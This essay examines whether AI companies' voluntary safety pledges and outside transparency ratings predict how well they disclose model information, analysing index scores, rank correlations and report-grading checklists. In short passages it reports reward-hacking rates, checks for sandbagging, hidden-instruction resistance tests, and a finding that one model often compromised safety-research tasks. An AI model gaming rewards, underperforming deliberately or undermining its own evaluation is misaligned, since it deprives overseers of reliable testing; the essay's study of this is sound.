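# Do voluntary AI safety commitments and transparency scores predict how well companies disclose?

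## The question and the instruments

AI developers, the companies that train and release large general-purpose AI models, make voluntary public promises about safety. Outside organisations score how much these companies tell the public. The promises and the scores do not always match. Mistral, a French developer, signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models in 2025. Yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 18 points out of 100, third from the bottom among 13 companies. IBM was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, but it scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history.

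The contrast is narrower than it looks because IBM also signed the European code and lacked only the Forum membership. IBM also wrote its own report for the index, while Mistral did not, so the researchers used whatever information they could find about Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest. On six indicators (single scored questions) where a point depends on something already public, the gap was smaller, with scores of 4.6 and 3.5 points.

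Two companies are too few to show whether knowing that a company has signed or joined a voluntary safety commitment, or ranked well on transparency, generally helps predict its disclosure quality. Disclosure quality here means how complete, specific, timely, checkable and candid a company's published information is.

### The signals

A pledge is the simplest signal. In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the White House on testing, security and public reporting, and the number of signatories later grew to 16. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some of the White House signatories, promised to publish safety frameworks. These policies set out which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

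Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is different because a company joins a standing body of its peers. In December 2025 the Forum's six members were its four founders plus Amazon and Meta.

Codes and reporting schemes are closer to law. The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers its models on the European market, and companies may sign the Code of Practice as one way to show compliance. The Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, is not based on a statute. Participating companies answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers.

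Outside groups can rate a company whether or not it has signed a commitment. University researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, regardless of what the information shows. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on how well they manage risk, using 37 indicators in six domains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

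### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House commitments on 21 July. Five days later the four founders announced the Frontier Model Forum.
- **October 2023.** The first Foundation Model Transparency Index covered ten companies, with an average score of 37. On 30 October the G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct.
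- **May 2024.** The second transparency index covered 14 companies, and the average rose to 58. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May.
- **Late 2024.** The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index, on six companies.
- **February 2025.** The OECD opened its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.
- **July 2025.** The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July. A week later Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, announced the second AI Safety Index.
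- **August 2025.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, with penalties to follow a year later.
- **December 2025.** The third AI Safety Index came out on 3 December, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) relayed its verdict. The third transparency index followed on 9 December, with 13 companies and an average of about 41; Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) is its authors' own summary.
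- **July 2026.** In the fourth AI Safety Index, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near specified danger thresholds.
- **August 2026.** Penalties under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models became available on 2 August.
- **September 2026.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, recount. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls.
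- **November 2026.** On 9 November the French presidency announced that seven companies, Mistral among them, had signed a text on informing others about known risks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions.
- **December 2026.** On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level compliance review by 31 January 2027, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A day later LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, a British-brokered text.

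The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, and Wan and colleagues finished scoring in 2025. The autumn 2026 texts came after both, so neither rating can show whether the texts' signatories disclose more.

### What "predict" can mean

In the weakest sense, a signal predicts good disclosure if the two occur together at the same time. Signing the European code meets this standard by a modest margin. Wan and colleagues found that the code's eight signatories, including xAI, which signed only part of it, averaged 11.2 points more than the five companies that had not signed (45 versus 33.8, based on their published scores). Scores varied widely within both groups. Signatories ranged from xAI at 14 to IBM at 95, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66 without signing.

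In a stronger sense, "predict" means to forecast, using a signal known today to improve a guess about what a company will publish later. A high rank on the transparency index has not forecast later disclosure well. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI led in 2023 but came last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first.

In the most demanding sense of "predict", a signal must add information about disclosure beyond what is already known about the company. A signal may correlate with disclosure only because it identifies a type of company that anyone could have recognised without it. A company's business model could explain such a correlation. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points in 2025, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. Wan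 and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about how the developer made a model because they take on some of its risk when they build on it.

Sorting the companies this way shrinks the advantage of the code's signatories from 11 points to about 3 in one group and 5 in the other. Among the four business-focused developers, the three signatories averaged 68.7 and the one non-signatory, AI21 Labs, scored 66. Among the other nine, the five signatories averaged 30.8 and the four non-signatories 25.8. Business focus therefore accounts for most of the signatories' apparent advantage, but with so few companies in each group, one different score could widen the gaps again or close them.

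The role of company size is harder to assess. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for startups. They list xAI among the established firms, but the 46.4 average leaves it out. With xAI included, the established firms average about 41, against about 40 for the seven startups, and the apparent advantage of size nearly disappears. Because the sample has only 13 companies, the classification of one company can change a finding.

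None of these senses implies that signing *causes* better disclosure. For the European code, the dates nearly rule that out. Companies and researchers prepared the reports for the 2025 index in May and June of that year, and the code appeared in July. Wan and colleagues believe that the code had not influenced the transparency they measured. The 11-point gap therefore reflects which companies chose to sign. A company that already publishes a good deal gives up little by signing a code that encourages publication, so disclosure may lead to signing rather than the reverse.

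A customer choosing between suppliers can use a signal that only identifies which companies disclose well, but a government deciding whether to collect more signatures needs to know whether signing changes what companies disclose. The ratings complicate matters because they can themselves prompt disclosure. For the 2024 index, companies wrote reports for the first time and made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, so some of the disclosure the researchers measured that year happened because they had asked for it.

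### Rank correlation

Several comparisons between ratings use rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same companies agree. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean there is no consistent relation. For example, four invented companies could be ranked once by how many pledges they have signed and once by a disclosure score.

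| Company | Pledges signed | Rank | Disclosure score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The usual formula, Spearman's, multiplies the sum of the squared differences by 6, divides by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of companies, and subtracts the result from 1. Here the sum is 2 and *n* is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

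With only four companies, a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so chance alone would produce one time in six. The measure also uses only the order of the scores, so it would not change if company B scored 95 instead of 70. It suits signals that come in degrees. For a yes-or-no signal such as Forum membership, it is more natural to compare the average scores of members and non-members.

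The same arithmetic applies to the six companies in all three transparency indices. Their order in 2023 was Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Amazon. In 2025 it was AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta. The squared differences in rank add up to 58, which gives a correlation of −0.66, so the 2023 ranking would have predicted the 2025 ranking better in reverse.

This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because chance would produce a figure at least that negative about one time in eleven. The measurement also changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and five of the six companies wrote their own reports in 2025, whereas the researchers had compiled all of them in 2023. The result is still enough to rule out treating an old transparency rank as a lasting trait of a company.

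### Disclosure and safety

Disclosure, meaning what a company tells the public, is different from safety, which concerns what the company does and how its models behave. A developer could announce that it had released a model without testing whether it could help people make biological weapons, which would be candid reporting of bad practice. Another could test carefully but publish only one paragraph about it.

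Companies earn points on the transparency index for disclosing information. One indicator, for example, gives credit for disclosing the risk thresholds a company uses, whether or not those thresholds are sensible. In the 2025 edition, a company could earn some points by stating that it lacked a figure and naming the party that held it.

The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives all nine companies a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. Anthropic, for example, received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The companies rank in a similar order in both domains, partly because of the method. The reviewers relied largely on public material and a company survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer, so a company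 with good practices that disclosed little about them would lose marks in both domains. Information sharing also supplies 10 of the 37 indicators, so the overall safety grade partly measures disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute compared what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding concerns practice, so commitments could still be a fair guide to how much a company publishes.

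A model is open when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. Open weights do not guarantee disclosure on other subjects. Stanford HAI counts IBM and AI21 Labs as open and very transparent, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as open and quite opaque. Mistral told Axios that the safety index penalises open developers, and argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe. The Mistral model that scored 18 had closed weights.

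Company grades also do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions about the safety index. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, although both developers hold a B- for information sharing. Two other Google models had the best results on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, so one developer can rank at the top or the bottom depending on the model and the test.

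## What makes a disclosure good

A company can publish a lot about a model without letting anyone judge its claims. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, 12 published results from tests of what their main model could do. The exception was Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun those tests. No company disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

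Wan and colleagues found similar gaps for risks and for mitigations, the measures a developer takes to make a model less dangerous.

| Subject | Companies that list what they trained for, considered or put in place | Companies that publish results | Companies that publish enough to rerun the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 8 | 3 | 0 |

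Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve did so for capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that the numbers differ because capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help customers who sue over harm.

A loosely worded question can hide these gaps. In the first two editions of the index, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concluded that this rewarded useless answers, such as calling a language model capable of "text generation". To earn the point in 2025, a company had to say which capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, when it refines a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Seven companies earned the point. The others tended to list things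 their models did well without saying whether they had trained the models for them. The researchers also tightened the earlier editions' vague definition of "reproducible" by requiring public code and prompts.

### Six properties

The most basic property is *existence*, meaning that the company has published something on the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations, spread over 16 pages, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, while its entry for DeepSeek's R1 is "None".

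*Completeness* means giving readers everything they need to interpret a result. A test score means little without a comparison, and for dangerous knowledge the natural comparison is a human expert. OpenAI and Anthropic both included human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures, in their reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left them out and compared the model only with other Gemini models, which showed it to be somewhat better than its predecessors. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than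 the model did.

A disclosure has *specificity* when its claims are precise enough to have one meaning. OpenAI was specific about ProtocolQA, another laboratory test, when it explained that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. By contrast, Anthropic described the subject of a private set of 33 bioweapons questions in general terms and gave no sample question, so a reader cannot tell whether the test requires a model to recall facts or plan an attack.

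OpenAI's use of the virology test falls between the two. OpenAI said it used a version with one correct answer per question, but did not say how that might affect the result. On this version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored an existing standard, but a sentence saying that the format was easier would have warned readers.

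A disclosure is *timely* if it arrives while people can still act on it. The transparency index gives a point to companies that test for risks before release and publish the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI earned this point, but Google did not earn it for Gemini 2.5. Reed and colleagues graded a version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report dated 27 June 2025, although the index had already taken Gemini 2.5 as Google's flagship in May. A company can lose the point by failing either requirement, so the missing point alone does not prove that Google published late.

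A good disclosure also includes how much time was allowed for review before a release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour review before the company deployed the model internally. The review included checks for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Because Anthropic gave the figure, readers can judge whether 24 hours was too short.

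*Checkability* means that someone outside the company can find out whether a claim is true. IBM was the only company in the transparency index to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines the card for two models that Anthropic released in 2026. Several of the strongest results in that card are hard for outsiders to check because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

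The last property, *candour*, is a willingness to report unfavourable results and give them due prominence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic said its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, but that it could not rule out that further tests would. Anthropic was less candid in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula, it stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the presence of test material in training data, which can inflate scores. Even so, Simula judged that Anthropic said more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

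### Grading the content of reports

The most detailed grading method covers a narrow subject. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is a checklist of 28 questions in six groups. They cover:

- the threat that a test is meant to measure;
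- how its makers built and scored it;
- how the testers drew out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation;
- the results and their uncertainty;
- the comparison with human performance;
- the conclusions that the company drew.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade how a test is reported, not the quality of the test. At most 23 of its questions apply to any one test, because some concern human graders, others concern automated graders, and some apply only to tests with a human comparison.

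Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately, then all three resolved any differences and sent the grades to the companies for objections. A report partly satisfied a criterion if it contained a defined minimum, and fully satisfied it if it also contained most items on a longer list.

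OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic at least partly met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. If we take the best reporting on each criterion from any of the three companies, they at least partly met 16 of 23, including 8 fully. None of the three gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

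Reed and colleagues limited their sample to three companies that had voluntarily committed to test for chemical and biological risk, and picked reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Even so, Anthropic's best result was 48% of the applicable criteria and Google DeepMind's was 26%. Knowing that a company made the promise therefore does little to predict how well it will report. The sample cannot show whether companies that made the promise report better than those that did not, because it includes only companies that made it. Three reports on one kind of risk are also a small basis for judging companies, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

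A wider study, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 AI agents. These are systems that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers used public material and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the record, but they made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

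The researchers found no information for 227 (17%) of the 1,350 entries, and none for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because much of an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, memory and permissions that its developer adds. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

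Some developers published a safety framework but no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found references to such frameworks for 15 agents, but developers disclosed internal safety results for at most five agents. At least ten of the 15 therefore had a framework but no disclosed internal results. Staufer and colleagues call this imbalance a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but are selective about the evidence.

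The agent index also complicates the earlier finding that developers selling mainly to businesses disclose more. Safety information was missing most often for agents built for businesses (66% of entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). The two indices cover different companies and are based on different questions. Many makers of business agents build on another company's model, and they tend to define safety as data security and compliance. A business customer may therefore learn a good deal about how IBM trained a model but very little about how a software supplier tested an agent built on one.

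The choice of questions can greatly change a company's standing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) had three language models vote on whether public documents covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The Atlas put xAI among the leaders at about 80%, while the transparency index gave it 14 out of 100. Neither score is a general measure of xAI's openness, because the two weight topics differently and cover different model versions. The Atlas assigns 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks, while the index assigns 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other inputs, where xAI earned at most three. The index scored Grok 3, and the Atlas used documents for the later Grok 4.1.

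*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way of presenting test results, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation is adequate. The proposal is built from 101,843 results on 635 benchmarks, and it too found systematic gaps in reporting.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the documents that accompany downloadable models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in documentation depth. The presence of safety terms was more closely associated with who developed the model than with its popularity or technical features. Documentation therefore seems to be a company habit, so a signal about the company could help predict it. However, the evidence for this habit comes from keywords, and a company can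 use the word "risk" without reporting any tests.

### One passage from 2026, graded

Simula's study compares Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It gives written judgements without scores, but one of its examples can be graded. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card reports that the UK government's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The grades here apply to the finding as Simula relays it.

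| Property | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Pass | Anthropic published the finding. |
| Completeness | Partial | The finding has a comparison point, the older versions, but a ratio needs the two rates behind it. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. |
| Specificity | Pass | The finding identifies the behaviour, the tester, the models and the size of the change. |
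| Timeliness | Pass | Anthropic put the result in the system card and did not leave it for a later paper. |
| Checkability | Partial | A body outside the company ran the test, but other researchers could not easily repeat it. |
| Candour | Partial | Anthropic included an unfavourable result but placed it under a reassuring headline. |

The test was especially hard to check when Simula published its analysis. A US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone to comply. Whatever the card contained, nobody outside the company could have rerun the test then.

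The candour grade is the most debatable. Simula's researchers see the passage as the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed, which would justify a fail. A partial grade seems fairer because the researchers knew about the decline only from the card itself, and would have had nothing to criticise if Anthropic had left it out. Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so the grade does not place Anthropic below its competitors.

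### Reasons to withhold

Companies sometimes have good reason to leave out details. A full description of how testers drew dangerous biological knowledge out of a model could help someone else do the same. Elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable, and companies may regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from being open about training data. If companies publish test questions, later models may train on them, which would invalidate the test.

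These reasons do not always justify as much secrecy as companies suggest. Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to disclose certain things, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft, as do six other companies in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. The evidence is weaker for trade secrets. IBM earned every point for disclosing the inputs to its model and put the total cost at about $10 million. But the developers whose models used the most computing power, according to outside estimates, are also the most secretive about how much they used, and they may have more to lose than IBM.

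None of these objections weakens the case for existence and timeliness, because a company can protect its methods and still say, on the day of release, that it ran a test. The case for candour is nearly as strong. Anthropic could admit its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 without publishing anything useful to someone building a weapon. Fear of lawsuits is a reason against candour, but a company that stays silent for that reason protects itself and leaves the public less informed.

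A disclosure that omits sensitive details can still be partly complete and specific. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive part of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, and printing the rest. They also argue that publishing one question is much less likely to contaminate future training data than publishing a whole test. Similarly, a company could report what share of a test appeared in its training data without listing the data's sources.

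Outsiders cannot rerun a test whose details are secret, so they need another way to check it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in place of sensitive details when they graded. Readers then have to trust the body that made the statement. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how the results appear. It proposes that reports describe who the auditors were, how the company selected them and what conflicts of interest they had.

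Secrecy also cannot explain most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, because for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of three direct competitors had published some of the information requested. The human scores missing from Google's report were already in published papers.

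## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The researchers who run the Foundation Model Transparency Index want to both measure and increase disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the first edition, states that one aim is to encourage developers to share more information. A company can therefore score well because it was already open, or because the researchers asked it 100 questions and it answered many of them.

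### From 100 questions to a score

The 100 yes-or-no indicators fall into three domains, ranging from the materials used to build a model to the people who use it.

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data (20), computing power (9), methods, cost and staffing (5) | 9.2 (27%) |
| Model | 30 | Properties and access (8), release (8), risks (5), mitigations (5), capabilities (4) | 13.8 (46%) |
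| Downstream | 36 | Usage and impact (12), rules on behaviour and use (9), monitoring after release (7), protections for those who build on the model (5), accountability (3) | 17.8 (49%) |

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as an adequate answer, and an example of such an answer. Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight in the total score is the number of indicators that cover it.

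For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 developers to write reports answering the index's questions about their flagship models. Seven agreed and were given four weeks, or up to six on request. The researchers scored six others anyway because of their importance: Anthropic and xAI for their advanced models, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for its image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. The remaining ten, which include Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A company that declines to take part may get a low score or no score at all, depending on how prominent the researchers think it is.

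For the six companies without reports, the researchers searched websites, model cards, papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. Extra information does not always earn an extra point, but the results suggest that a careful manual search misses a good deal of public material. Every company's 2023 score relied on a manual search.

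Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who each gave points at random to 41% of the indicators, the final average, would agree about 52% of the time by chance. The disagreements come to about 11 per company, and neighbouring companies in the middle of the 2025 table are only one to five points apart, so small differences in rank there mean little.

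Finally, the researchers sent every company its draft scores, whether or not it had written a report. Companies had a week to make a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, going from 47 to 66. The average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote reports, because 68 points divided by seven is 9.71, and no whole number of points divided by all 13 companies gives that figure. If so, those seven would have averaged about 44 points without the response phase, instead of 54.

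### Three editions

The table lists each company's 2025 score and any scores from earlier editions. A company counts as selling to businesses if it offers developers direct access to its flagship model but has no consumer app in Google's Play Store. It counts as selling to consumers if it has only the app.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | Author of the 2025 report | Customers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
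|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | Businesses | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | Businesses | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | Businesses | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | Both | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | Both | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | Businesses | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | Both | 48 | 49 | 35 |
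| DeepSeek | R1 | Researchers | Both | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | Consumers | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | Both | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Researchers | Both | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Researchers | Consumers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | Both | – | – | 14 |
| *Average of all companies scored* | | | | *37* | *58* | *41* |

The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one passage, but 46 and 31 elsewhere. Only the second pair produces their published average of 40.69.

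No company did well in the first edition of the index, in 2023. Meta came first with 54. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which announced the edition, included a warning from Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, that companies were becoming less transparent.

The 2025 edition seems to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented it as current on 13 October 2026, and there was no sign of a fourth edition by then. The paper on the 2025 edition came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so a 2026 citation refers to the same scores.

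### The fall from 58 to 41

Most of the drop in the average score comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, but Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported it as a decline in overall disclosure.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
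| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The five developers that dropped out of the index after 2024 had averaged about 63 points. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and none of them wrote a report. This turnover accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point drop in the average score. Much of the rest comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that wrote reports fell from 14 to 7, even though the researchers had asked more companies to write them.

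Five of the seven companies in the last row scored lower in 2025, and the median of the seven fell from 56 to 41. The average doesn't show this decline because IBM and Writer made big gains.

The questions changed as well. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some changes, such as stricter standards for describing capabilities and for reproducible tests, made points harder to earn. Others made them easier, such as asking about only the five largest training data sources of each kind rather than every source. The researchers narrowed that question because companies had disclosed nothing in response to the broader one. Nobody has scored the same disclosures under both sets of questions, so it is unclear whether the 2025 edition was harder overall.

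The average score did not fall for every subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani also helped write, cited the 2024 edition's averages of 47% for risks and 31% for mitigations to show policymakers how little companies disclosed. In 2025 the average for risks fell to 32%, but the average for mitigations rose to 37%. Neither change is good evidence that disclosure got worse or better, because the researchers had changed both groups of questions.

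The best evidence of a real decline is in what particular companies stopped saying. Wan and colleagues compared answers from 2024 and 2025 and found several cases that do not depend on how anyone counts points:

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and then gave no figure.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and then named nobody.
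- OpenAI had also described how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policies, with warnings, suspensions and bans. Its card for o3 says little more on the subject than that the model can refuse to generate an image.
- Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but made no similar statement about Llama 4.

### Forecasting next year's score

The correlation between the 2023 and 2025 rankings is −0.66, so companies did not keep roughly the same order over those two years, as they would have if transparency were a stable trait. The 2024 scores allow the same test for 2023 to 2024 and for 2024 to 2025, and the second comparison can use nine companies instead of six.

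| Editions compared | Companies | Sum of squared rank differences | Rank correlation | Odds of a result at least as extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 6 | 26 | 0.26 | 1 in 3 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 6 | 26 | 0.26 | 1 in 3 |
| 2023 and 2025 | 6 | 58 | −0.66 | 1 in 11 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 9 | 72 | 0.40 | 1 in 7 |

For the nine companies, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 72)/(9 × 80) = 0.40. The ranking carried over slightly from one year to the next, but chance could easily produce correlations this weak. The ranking did not carry over across two years, mostly because AI21 Labs rose in the first year and Meta fell in the second.

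Forecast error is another measure of predictive value, and it accounts for the size of the changes. A forecast in 2024 that each of the nine companies would get the same score again would have been off by an average of 16.6 points. Predicting the group's 2024 average of 55.3 for every company would have been off by an average of 21.0 points. Knowing a company's 2024 score therefore improved the forecast by about four points, on a scale where the highest and lowest of the nine later scores were 77 points apart.

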